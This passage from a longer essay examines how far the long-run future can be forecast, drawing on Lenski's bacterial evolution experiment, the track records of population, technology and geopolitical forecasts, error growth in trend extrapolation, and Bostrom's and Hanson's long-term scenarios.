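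Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, reported on the first 50,000 generations. Average fitness had risen to about 1.7, and the populations differed much less from one another than from their ancestor. The averages closely followed the curve

fitness = (1 + bt)<sup>a</sup>,

where t is the number of generations, a is about 0.095 and b about 0.005. This gives roughly 1.26 after 2,000 generations, 1.45 after 10,000 and 1.7 after 50,000. When the team fitted the curve to the first 20,000 generations alone, it predicted the next 30,000 well. Nobody could have said which mutations would produce these gains.

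Six of the twelve populations evolved faults in DNA repair that raised their mutation rates about a hundredfold, which changed the process that produced new variants. Their fitness rose somewhat faster than that of the others, but still followed a curve of the same general shape.

The researchers took a long time to find the right curve, however. Using data from the first 10,000 generations, Lenski and Travisano (1994) described fitness as nearly static over the second half of that period and fitted a curve that levels off. That curve implied little further improvement. The newer one has no upper limit. Wiser and colleagues used it to calculate that fitness would reach about 4.7 after 2.5 billion generations, or about a million years in the laboratory. This is a long-run forecast of a broad feature, but it assumes that someone keeps the experiment running.

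The experiment also produced a surprise. Each flask contains citrate, which helps to keep iron dissolved, but *E. coli* normally can't feed on it when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the populations did. By generation 31,500, some bacteria in one of the twelve had evolved the ability. There was far more citrate than glucose in the flask, and the population soon grew several times larger.

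Blount, Borland and Lenski used the frozen samples to test whether this was just a very rare mutation (*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli*, 2008). If it was, bacteria from any point in the population's history should have been about equally likely to produce it. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral strain, or among 9 trillion descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later generations produced them significantly more often. They concluded that an earlier mutation, which arose by generation 20,000, had made the later step possible or much more likely.

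Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) dispute how unusual the event was. They grew *E. coli* under conditions that favoured citrate use more strongly, and obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some within as few as 12 generations. So the rarity of the change depended partly on how Lenski's team ran the flasks. This supports the forecast that some bacteria will evolve to use citrate if it is the main food available, but nobody could have used it to predict when this would happen in Lenski's experiment, or in which flask.

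Population size is the most instructive feature here. A forecaster in 1988 could have argued that glucose limited the number of bacteria, and that no mutation could create energy. Mutations never did create energy, but the population was limited by the energy the bacteria could use, and evolution changed that amount. A forecaster who had counted all the chemical energy in the flask would have set a much higher limit and been right, but the forecast would have been too loose to be much use for the first 30,000 generations. Wiser and colleagues also cut short the fitness record of the citrate-using population, because comparing it with its ancestor no longer measured the same thing. The common curve therefore describes what happened without the largest innovation.

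### Contingency and convergence

Biologists have long argued about whether the broad course of evolution is predictable. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, and replaying it. He thought small early differences would lead to completely different animals, almost certainly without humans. His main evidence was the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed containing animals with many strange body plans. Gould believed nobody looking at these animals at the time could have told which would leave descendants.

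Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he collected hundreds of cases of convergence, in which unrelated lineages evolved similar features. Bats and toothed whales both find prey by echo, for example, and a South American relative of the marsupials had sabre teeth much like those of sabre-toothed cats. He inferred that most problems have only a few good solutions, which evolution reaches repeatedly. In his view, something like human intelligence was close to inevitable once life had become complex.

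Gould and Conway Morris disagree less about broad features than it may seem. Gould accepted that physical laws restrict the general forms of organisms, but thought that almost everything we find interesting could still vary within those limits. Conway Morris didn't claim that evolution would repeat every detail. Much of their dispute is about whether human-like intelligence is a broad feature or a detail. Convergence is weak evidence on that question, because language and advanced technology have evolved only once on Earth. A list of convergences, like a list of simultaneous discoveries, also leaves out everything that happened only once.

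In a review of experiments and field studies, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) found that evolution repeats itself more often when lineages start out similar. Lizards of the genus *Anolis*, for instance, evolved much the same set of body types on each of the four large Caribbean islands, with long legs on tree trunks near the ground and short ones on twigs. Similarly, people in several parts of the world took up farming independently after the last ice age, and people in Mesopotamia and Mesoamerica invented writing without contact. But these people all belonged to one species, had similar needs and started from similar ways of life, so we should expect more repetition among them than among distantly related animals.

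This evidence is also becoming harder to get. We know that one population in twelve evolved the ability to use citrate because Lenski kept twelve separate populations. Today's societies trade and communicate so much that humanity is closer to one population than to several independent ones.

### Rose and Turchin on patterns in history

Michael Rose, an emeritus professor of evolutionary biology at the University of California, Irvine, thinks that human inventiveness leaves history without long-lasting patterns. His argument starts with brain size, which he describes in *The Perplexing Human Brain* as increasing slowly at first, then very fast over roughly the last million years, and then levelling off. He attributes the fast phase to an arms race. Weapons allowed a small but cunning person to defeat a stronger one, so out-scheming one's rivals was always an advantage. The same general intelligence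 also helped with hunting and toolmaking, which partly offset the drawbacks of a bigger brain. The result, he says, is "a kind of Darwinian free will", meaning that people can solve problems in an open-ended way instead of following behaviour that evolved for particular situations.

Rose extends the argument to history in a post called *Amplified Mental Arms Races Foster Free Will*. Turchin quotes him as concluding that the rise and fall of civilisations follows no detailed predictable arcs, because people keep innovating their way out of their own structures. Rose allows for some minor regularities, including Turchin's, but thinks they help little in predicting when a war will start or a stock market will crash.

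Rose's account of the brain is hard to reconcile with the stronger version of this claim. He says the brain stopped growing because it had reached physical and metabolic limits. If so, at least one broad feature of the arms race's outcome was fairly predictable, even though its tricks were unforeseeable. Someone who knew how much energy a brain needs and how large a head can pass through the birth canal could have expected growth to stop somewhere without knowing any of the tricks.

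Turchin attributes unpredictability to chaos rather than inventiveness. He argues that most human dealings reward predictability, and he cites studies in which researchers predicted people's locations and activities from their smartphones. He also argues that large groups are predictable. It is very hard to tell whether a particular person will commit suicide, but he says the number of suicides in the United States in 2026 can be predicted with a small margin of error.

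His example works because individual deviations largely cancel out. If about 49,000 people die by suicide in a typical year and the deaths are independent, chance alone will usually move the total by only about 220, or less than half a percent. But averaging doesn't remove changes that affect many people at once. The United States had 29,350 suicides in 2000. A forecaster who adjusted only for population growth would have expected about 34,000 in 2018, but there were about 48,300. The total was much harder to predict over 18 years than from one year to the next, because whatever determines the rate had changed.

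Whether we can foresee broad features depends on why history is unpredictable. If history were chaotic but kept the same rules, we couldn't say when a given state would collapse, but we might know how often states collapse. If people's innovations break such patterns, those frequencies will change too.

There is some evidence that collapses follow a regular pattern. Tony Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, finds that the lifespans of agrarian civilisations follow what biologists call a Type II survivorship curve, in which the risk of dying is the same at every age. If that risk were 20% per century, about 80 of 100 civilisations would survive their first century, 64 their second and 51 their third. However, Scheffer and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, studied 324 premodern states and found that the risk rose over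 roughly the first two centuries. The two studies count different things, so both could be right, but a forecaster would have to decide which curve applies to a given society. Neither data set can show whether its pattern survived industrialisation, which is the kind of change Rose has in mind.

### A growth curve without a list of goods

Some people who think new possibilities can't be listed in advance have still derived a broad pattern. In *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman (2018) assume that people make new goods by modifying old ones or combining several of them. Most combinations are useless, but each has a small chance of producing something new, and that chance shrinks as more goods are combined. The model counts the kinds of goods without specifying what they are. Devereaux and colleagues treat later work of this sort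 as an application of the adjacent possible to technology and economic growth.

The number of combinations rises much faster than the number of goods. Ten goods make 45 pairs and 120 triples, whereas a hundred make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. A version with pairs only is enough to show the effect. Suppose that people start with 10 kinds of goods, and that each year one pair in 5,000 leads to a new kind. If we treat growth as continuous, the number of kinds after t years is roughly

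10,000 / (1,000 − t).

There are 20 kinds after 500 years, 100 after 900 and 1,000 after 990. The same rule applies throughout, so the explosion in the last century has no special cause. Koppl and his co-authors explain the Industrial Revolution this way. They think the underlying process has been the same for at least 200,000 years and was certain to produce a very long period of slow change followed by a sudden takeoff.

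The model is a useful reply to anyone who thinks that unlisted possibilities rule out every long-run forecast. Its main variable is a total, which can follow a rule even if nobody can name the goods it will include. But the model depends on the assumption that this rule stays the same while everything else changes, which a believer in self-revision would question. It was also built with knowledge of the Industrial Revolution.

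Even if the rule is right, the timing is very sensitive to the numbers. If one pair in 10,000 succeeds instead of one in 5,000, the takeoff comes after 2,000 years instead of 1,000. A forecaster in year 500 who saw that the number of goods had doubled since the start might expect it to double again, to 40, by year 1,000. According to the formula, it would be 10,000 in year 999 and infinite a year later. Since nobody can make infinitely many kinds of goods, some limit outside the model has to take over before then, and the model doesn't specify that limit or how growth continues afterwards.

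The explosion also depends on the chance of success staying the same as goods accumulate. If that chance halves each time the number of goods doubles, growth is only exponential, and 10 kinds of goods become about 27 after 1,000 years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) gives some reason to expect such a decline. It estimates that doubling the density of computer chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a fairly steady rate because companies kept hiring more researchers, which can't continue forever with a population of limited size.

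## How well have forecasts from present trends done?

In January 1902, the novelist H. G. Wells gave a lecture called *The Discovery of the Future* at the Royal Institution in London. He argued that scientists had worked out a great deal about the distant past, and that people could learn about the future in a similar way. He thought nobody would ever be able to foretell what would happen to a particular person, but that general forecasts should be possible because individuals average out as their numbers increase. Turchin reasons similarly about the number of suicides in a country. Wells was less hopeful about predicting what might come after humanity, which he called "the most insoluble question in the whole world".

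Wells had already published a book of forecasts, *Anticipations* (1901), in which he wrote that a successful aeroplane would very probably fly before 1950. The Wright brothers flew one in 1903. He also wrote that he couldn't imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocating its crew and sinking. Examples like these can support almost any view of forecasting, so studies that check a whole set of forecasts, including the bad ones, are better evidence. The most useful of these studies cover horizons of about 20 to 40 years. Some of the forecasters used trend extrapolation, which assumes that a measured pattern of change will continue, and others relied on their own judgement.

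### Population

The United Nations has published projections of world population since the 1950s. Its demographers start from the number of people of each age in a country, apply assumed rates of birth, death and migration, and add up the countries. In 1958 they projected 6.28 billion people for the year 2000. That was 3.6% higher than the UN's 1998 estimate of 6.06 billion, which the National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) used for comparison. A projection from 1968 was 7% too high, and none of the others the Council checked was off by more than 4%.

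This is partly because most people alive today will still be alive in thirty years. Errors for different countries also partly cancel out in the world total.

The record for single countries is worse. Across ten sets of projections made between 1974 and 1992, the average error, counting overestimates and underestimates alike, was just under 5% after 5 years and 17% after 30. Some errors were over 50%. After 20 years, the average error was 19% for countries with fewer than a million people and 4% for those with at least 100 million.

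Accuracy also varied with age. In 15-year projections for Europe and Northern America, the UN expected 12% too many children under five and 12% too few people aged 80 or over. For people between about 15 and 64, the errors in major world regions stayed within 2%. These people had already been born when the UN made its projections, whereas the number of children under five depended on decisions their parents had not yet made.

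The projections of world population are weaker evidence than they look. According to the National Research Council, all the projections for 2000 were too high, mainly because fertility in several countries fell faster than demographers expected. The projections shared a mistake, so they don't count as many independent successes. The estimates used to check projections also change. The UN revised its estimate of the 1950 world population seventeen times between 1951 and 1996.

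Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) compares the projections made since 1968 with newer estimates. Most were within 1% or 2%, and none was off by more than 5%. The Council found a larger error in the 1968 projection, and part of the difference may come from revisions to the estimates. Projections from the 1950s were often wrong by more than 10%, according to the article, so the accuracy of the 1958 projection may have been partly luck.

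Population projections for 2100 have already changed a lot. In 2019, the UN expected 10.9 billion people in 2100, with slow growth continuing after that. Three years later, it expected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the mid-2080s. Even the lower figure may be too high. *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (Wood Mackenzie, 2026) reports that China's population is already 9.6 million below the UN's 2024 projection. That is only 0.7% of its population, but China's birth rate in 2025 was about 10% lower than the UN had expected, at 5.6 births per 1,000 people instead of 6.2. An error of that size in births hardly affects the total population at first, but affects it much more once the missing children would have had children of their own.

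Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick examined 236 countries and found fertility declining in 219 of them, according to APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, a Russian news report from 2026. They estimate that if the trend continues, world population will peak at around 9 billion by 2056. The UN's forecast at the time was a peak of 10.3 billion about thirty years after that. Both forecasts start from much the same births and deaths but assume that different parts of the pattern will continue.

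### A hundred inventions

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable success, to 5, for a prediction that made them wonder what the authors were thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

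About 45% of the forecasts passed. The highest ratings went to cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses for lasers. The lowest went to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and inexpensive defence against ballistic missiles. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, a much higher share than in any other field.

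Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each of their 100 innovations a "great likelihood", and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. They may have expected 90–95% of the list to come true, or only thought that most items had a good chance. But they gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations even odds, "give or take a factor of five", which means probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If they thought the first 100 were more likely than these, they must have given each a probability above 83%. On either reading, a 45% success rate was poor.

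It is harder to say whether the forecasts were poor. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to estimate the chances of the same 100 innovations. A score of 45% might be good if most of them were long shots, but poor if engineers were already building them. Some forecasts were also too vague to judge. The experts largely agreed about satellite broadcasts, but they differed widely on items such as "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills".

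In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay looks at the same forecasts and argues that anyone who had projected the pace of change from 1966 would have expected far too much in materials, transport and medicines, and too little in electronics. This can be consistent with Albright's finding that forecasts about computers were the most accurate, because a yes-or-no item can't show an underestimate. "Pervasive business use of computers" would have been correct even with a thousandth of today's computers. Kahn and Wiener could therefore be right about the direction of change in computing, while someone extrapolating its speed would have been badly wrong.

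Their list survives in full, whereas most old forecasts that people still quote are famous because they came true or failed in an amusing way. If 1,000 people each guess the outcomes of ten coin tosses, about one will get all ten right, and a collection of famous predictions may contain only that person's guesses. Going back to the original documents doesn't always help. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, many old long-range forecasts are too imprecise to score. Others are precise, but the data needed to check them are secret or hard to find, or nobody measures the quantity reliably any more.

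The article quotes a 1980 forecast that has neither problem. The forecast was for world population to grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The figure for 2000 is about 5% too high compared with the UN's 1998 estimate.

### Nuclear weapons and borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock showed that political experts often forecast badly over periods of up to five years. In 1988 and 1997, he also asked small groups of experts for longer-range forecasts. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored those forecasts once 25 years had passed.

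Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave the probability that each of about twenty countries or groups would declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. In total, participants made roughly 2,800 forecasts about nuclear weapons and 3,700 about borders. Each forecast's score was the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

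These are the average scores for 25-year forecasts:

| Subject | Share of events that happened | Score for always forecasting that share | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New declared nuclear powers | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Secessions and border changes | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The third column is a demanding comparison because it uses the number of events that happened by 2022, which nobody could have known in 1997. Both groups beat it on both subjects. On nuclear weapons, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the events that happened and 9% to those that didn't. On borders, the figures were 37% and 14%, and specialists did no better than other forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on engineering that experts understand well, whereas political scientists know less about what makes borders change.

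However, the nuclear result rests on only three events, the tests by India and Pakistan in 1998 and by North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea count twice because they were on the list in both years. The researchers also chose things that rarely change, to give the forecasters a chance. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, attributes the good scores to fairly easy questions and unusually able forecasters.

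Tetlock and colleagues checked how the scores would change if history had gone slightly differently. Counting Iran as having acquired the bomb slightly increased the specialists' lead. If Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had seceded, the comparison on borders would have stayed about the same. But a nuclear war would have reversed one of the rankings. In 1997, the specialists on nuclear weapons put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. None were used, so the specialists scored better. If they had been, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, where lower is better.

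A good record of forecasting humanity's survival may only mean that a rare disaster hasn't happened yet. Scoring rules also differ in how well they separate good and bad forecasts of such disasters. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a squared score of 0.98 and one who gave it 10% gets 0.81, so the two look almost equally bad. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such events, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Under this rule the first forecaster scores 4.6, twice the second's 2.3.

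They also fitted a curve to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended it. On the extended curve, forecasts of border changes stop beating a constant guess of 50% soon after the fifty-year mark, while the specialists' forecasts about nuclear weapons still beat it after a century. A century is a long way to extend a curve fitted to three horizons, and a constant guess of 50% is easy to beat when events are rare.

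### The costs of technologies

Cost forecasts can be tested on a much larger scale, because one method can be applied to many technologies and the results are numbers. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly got cheaper. For each one, they chose a date in the past, calculated the average rate of change over the previous five years, and assumed it would continue. If a product's cost had fallen from $100 to $60 in five years, this method would forecast $36 after another five years and about $22 after ten. They repeated this for every possible starting year, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

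The researchers wanted to know whether they could predict how large the forecasts' errors would be. For each forecast, they divided the error in the logarithm of the cost by the usual size of that technology's yearly fluctuations, to compare steady technologies with erratic ones. The squares of these errors grew with the horizon about as fast as a simple formula implied. They were roughly twice as large as they would have been if each year's fluctuation were independent of the last, which the researchers could account for by allowing successive changes to be correlated. At the longer horizons, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast.

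Trends sometimes broke, but not often or severely enough to make forecasting from them useless. Farmer and Lafond used past trends to forecast the price of solar panels, which had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. They expected the decline to continue but gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Stating that chance made their forecast more useful than a single figure would have been. By contrast, experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were for several decades only about a third of the actual cost.

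The choice of technologies probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that didn't show a clear improvement by the end of the data, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and maize, but a forecaster in the past couldn't have known which ones to leave out. Most of the remaining 53 are chemicals. Much of the data on these comes from a book published in 1972, so it leaves out any effect of the 1973 oil crisis on their prices.

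Some long records contain no lasting trend. The price of coal, adjusted for inflation, has gone up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years and is now roughly what it was in 1890. A forecaster who extrapolated a decade of rising or falling prices over the next century would usually have been wrong.

### How error grows even if the trend never breaks

The formula that Farmer and Lafond tested also shows what happens at longer horizons. Suppose the logarithm of some quantity changes every year by a fixed amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of σ. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. A forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the changes over the past n years, then projects it m years ahead.

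Her forecast can go wrong in two ways. The first is that new shocks will accumulate. Each has a variance of σ², so m of them have a variance of mσ². The second is that her estimate of the drift is slightly off, because past shocks affected it. The estimate has a variance of σ²/n, and since she applies the same estimate in each of the m years, the error grows in proportion to m and its variance in proportion to m². The total is

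variance = σ²(m + m²/n).

Suppose σ is 0.1, which means that the quantity typically departs from its trend by about 10% in a year, and that she has 30 years of data. One standard deviation of error then corresponds to the following factors:

| Horizon | If she knew the drift exactly | If she estimates it from 30 years |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 years | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 years | 2.7 | 8 |
| 1,000 years | 24 | 10<sup>8</sup> |

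A factor of 8 means the true value could easily be eight times the forecast or an eighth of it. Over ten years, most of the error comes from new shocks. When the forecast period is longer than the historical record, error in the estimated drift matters more than new shocks, and over a thousand years it accounts for nearly all the error.

For example, suppose the forecaster finds average growth of 3% a year. With these numbers, the standard error of her estimate is about 1.8 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 1% or 5%. The difference hardly matters over one year, but it becomes enormous over a thousand. Growth of 3% would multiply the quantity by about 10<sup>13</sup>, while a range of one standard deviation either way runs from about 10<sup>5</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup>. A longer record would reduce the error, but even 1,000 years of data would leave the forecast uncertain by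 a factor of nearly 90. Most measured trends in AI capability rest on only a few years of data, which makes the error larger.

These figures assume that the drift and the typical size of the shocks never change, that the shocks are independent, and that the forecaster knows σ. They also assume that nothing stops the quantity from growing or shrinking indefinitely. If successive changes are related as Farmer and Lafond estimated for their technologies, the factor at 100 years rises from 8 to about 17.

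A self-revising process is likely to violate the assumption of constant drift. Suppose the drift moves up or down at random by about 0.2 percentage points a year. This would be hard to notice in 30 years of data, and at 100 years it only raises the factor from 8 to about 11. But at 1,000 years it raises the factor from 10<sup>8</sup> to about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup>. So even slow changes in the rules can eventually cause most of the error if they keep accumulating.

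### Quantities that correct themselves

Forecast errors can also level off. Suppose a quantity has a normal level and each year moves a tenth of the way back to it. With the same yearly shocks as before, and a forecaster who knows the normal level, one standard deviation of forecast error is a factor of 1.24 after 10 years and 1.26 after 100. It is still 1.26 after 1,000 years, because the effects of early shocks fade. This fading resembles what Israeli and Goldenfeld call irrelevant information in automata.

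For many things that people want to forecast, a large change causes a reaction that limits or reverses it. If the price of a crop doubles, farmers plant more of it, which brings the price down. If a herd outgrows its pasture, some of the animals starve. Other quantities have fixed limits. The share of workers in construction can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a forecast of it can't be wrong by a factor of 10<sup>8</sup>, as a forecast of total output can. But a limit isn't enough to make a forecast useful, because the quantity can still change greatly within it, as agriculture's share of American jobs did when it collapsed.

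Forecasters can also wrongly assume that something pulls a trend toward a particular level. Until around 2000, UN demographers generally assumed that fertility would eventually settle near 2.1 children per woman, the level at which a population replaces itself. In many countries it fell well below that and kept falling. No mechanism forces couples to have just enough children to keep the population constant. Coal prices may be another example. They appear to keep returning to a normal level, but Farmer and Lafond report that the data are also consistent with a random walk without drift. If prices do follow such a walk, their next thousand years could look very different from the past 150.

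Even a real tendency toward an outcome lasts only as long as its cause, so a forecast over centuries also has to consider whether people could remove that cause. For example, competition among states is one of the causes that keep taxes in place.

### From decades to millennia

The longest forecast with a known outcome in these studies is the UN's 1958 projection, which looked 42 years ahead. For forecasts a few decades ahead, the evidence supports Wells fairly well on world population, the number of working-age adults, and the costs of many technologies that are already improving. It supports him less well on births, small countries and borders, and hardly at all on lists of new inventions outside computing and communication.

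A thousand years is more than twenty times as long as any of these tests, so small errors have much longer to compound. The UN's 1968 projection was 7% too high after 32 years, which means it overstated average growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year. The same annual error over a thousand years would make a forecast about eight times too high, and the record gives no evidence that the error would stay that small. The 1968 projection was also easier to make because most of the people alive then were still alive in 2000, whereas probably nobody alive today will be alive in 3000.

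A good record over decades therefore can't by itself support a forecast over millennia. Forecasting that far ahead requires some other reason to think a quantity will stay within a certain range, such as a physical limit or a selection pressure that people cannot remove.

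## What can be said about the next thousand or million years?

Some forecasts get easier as the horizon gets longer. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gives the example of a traveller whose location may be unknown after one hour, but who will almost certainly have reached her destination after five. He adds that the future is partly predictable even if a forecaster can only rule out one outcome, or has good reason to think one outcome more likely than another.

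Writers have studied where humanity could end up by listing all the possible outcomes, looking for patterns in economic growth, asking what competition favours, and working out what physics allows.

### Four families of outcome

Bostrom sorts the possible futures into four families:

- **Extinction:** humanity dies out and nothing replaces it.
- **Recurrent collapse:** civilisation keeps falling and recovering.
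- **Plateau:** technology levels off near today's level or somewhat above it.
- **Posthumanity:** technology or economic growth changes human life radically, for example by making people live far longer.

The list predicts very little by itself, because its outcomes cover every possibility. On a graph of humanity's technological capability over time, with a band drawn around the present level, the curve can fall below the band, rise above it, or stay inside it, either steadily or in swings. But the list is coarse enough to write without naming any future inventions, so it avoids Kauffman's objection that new possibilities can't be listed in advance.

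Bostrom derives a forecast from the list by asking how the odds change as we look further ahead. Suppose a civilisation inside the band has a 1% chance per century of leaving it for good. The chance that it is still inside is 90% after 1,000 years, 37% after 10,000 and 0.004% after 100,000. Recurrent collapse and plateau therefore become less likely over longer periods, while the chance that humanity will at some point have died out or become posthuman can only rise.

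This assumes that the chance of leaving doesn't shrink too quickly. If it starts at 1% and halves every century, the chance of ever leaving is only about 2%. A society that revises its own rules might make the chance shrink on purpose. Bostrom's example is a very stable political system that uses powerful surveillance to preserve the status quo. He thinks this is unlikely, because a ban on further technology would have to cover every country and last for tens of thousands of years. The surveillance might also change human life so much that the result no longer counted as a plateau.

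Even if the argument works, we can't infer from it whether humanity will go extinct or become posthuman. Suppose the chance per century is 1% for extinction and 2% for posthumanity. In the long run, a third of such civilisations die out without becoming posthuman. The share is the same if the chances are 0.1% and 0.2%, though it takes ten times as long. So a forecaster needs only the ratio of the two chances, but nobody has a good way of estimating it. Bostrom reports that the philosopher John Leslie put the chance of extinction within five centuries at 30%, which is about 7% per century if the risk is constant. The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving this century. Bostrom warns that people who think the danger is severe may be more likely to write books about it.

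The risk of extinction may also change. Bostrom suggests that the next few centuries could be unusually dangerous, and that humanity would be much safer after that if it had settled other planets or had superintelligent machines to help it plan. If the risk is 10% in each of the next three centuries and 0.1% per century after that, humanity has about a 27% chance of surviving 100,000 years. If the risk stays at 10% per century, the chance is around 10<sup>-46</sup>. The long-run forecast therefore depends almost entirely on whether people change the rules that set the risk.

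Bostrom also proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture, which is that if research doesn't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If he is right, the order of discoveries would matter only for a while. A forecaster could predict that people will learn to slow ageing, if that is physically possible, without knowing how.

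He does not treat the conjecture as certain, since some possible technologies may always remain too difficult, or nobody may ever develop them. Lenski's experiment shows how a possible capability can fail to develop, since all twelve populations of bacteria could have evolved citrate use and only one did. Unlike bacteria, researchers can look for a capability deliberately, but they have to want it first. Having a capability also doesn't determine what people will do with it.

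### Growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, looks for a pattern in how the rules of growth have changed. He uses 54 estimates of world product, the total value of everything people produce, going back two million years. In the model he prefers, the economy has grown in three modes, each with its own doubling time:

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed compared with the previous mode |
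|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 246 times faster |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times faster |

If the next growth mode is faster by a similar factor, the economy will double every one or two weeks. Hanson thinks this could start within a century, and mentions computers that replace most human labour as a possible cause. This is an ambitious reply to the argument from self-revision, because Hanson accepts that the rules of growth change but claims that the changes are regular.

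Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. World product actually grew by a factor of 37 between 1900 and 2000. A model that adds four exponential curves predicted a factor of 35, but his preferred three-mode model predicted only 22, because it dated the industrial transition to about 2060. He concludes that the three-mode model is better at predicting growth rates than timing.

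The values in the table and Hanson's estimate of how gradually industry takes over imply that world product should have grown by a factor of about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019. It only doubled. That error isn't terrible for a model that covers two million years, but it suggests that the 6.3-year doubling time may be too short.

The pattern is also based on very few cases, since only two of the speed-ups in the table are between modes of economic growth. If we treat them as random draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95% range for the next doubling time is about 50 minutes to 12 years, and the upper end is slower than the industrial mode. Hanson adds a third case, the 152-fold speed-up from the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, to the growth of the hunting economy. Including it narrows the range to between three days and eight weeks. So nearly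 all the precision comes from treating brain size as an earlier stage of economic growth, although Hanson says the two aren't directly comparable.

Holtz makes a similar objection in his forum comments, collected in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*. He doubts that two transitions can show that history has lawlike phases. Ege Erdil replied that nobody can just assume present growth will continue forever either, so any forecast needs some model. This is fair, but a model based on two transitions should have very wide error bars.

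Others see one continuous acceleration in the same history. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses an equation whose core is

growth rate = s × y<sup>B</sup>,

where y is world product and s is a constant. From data since 10,000 BC, he estimates B at 0.55. Every time the economy doubles, its growth rate therefore rises by 46%, and the next doubling takes only 68% as long. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 68, the one after that 47, and infinitely many fit into about 315 years. After adding random shocks, Roodman gets a median date of 2047 for world product to become infinite.

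In this model, the probability that world product never becomes infinite is about 10<sup>-69</sup>, even though infinite output is physically impossible. Roodman takes this result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its growth over the last two centuries suggests. It might grow enormously, perhaps because of AI, or collapse if it destroys resources it needs. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used the same type of equation for population and found that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. As of October 2026, there are a little over eight billion people, and population growth has been slowing since the 1960s.

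Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that the early data can support either pattern. He traced one influential set of population estimates, covering 10,000 BC to 400 BC, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He thinks the Industrial Revolution may have been a one-off change. One commenter replied that three exponential curves fit the data since 1500 badly, even though they have more adjustable parameters than a model of continuous acceleration. The commenter accepted, though, that the estimates for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too unreliable to show whether growth was speeding up.

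Economists even disagree about the shape of recent growth. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity tends to rise by similar amounts each year, not by similar percentages. The two patterns are hard to tell apart over a decade. But if productivity rises by 2% this year and by the same absolute amount every year after that, it will be 21 times today's level in a thousand years, compared with about 400 million times if it keeps rising by 2% a year.

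None of these growth patterns could last for a million years. Hanson calculates that even a growth mode with a doubling time of two years would complete twenty doublings, more than any earlier mode, within forty years. He expects the economy to reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades of a transition to such a mode. We might learn something from a growth model about how the economy approaches those limits, but not about what happens afterwards.

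### What competition favours

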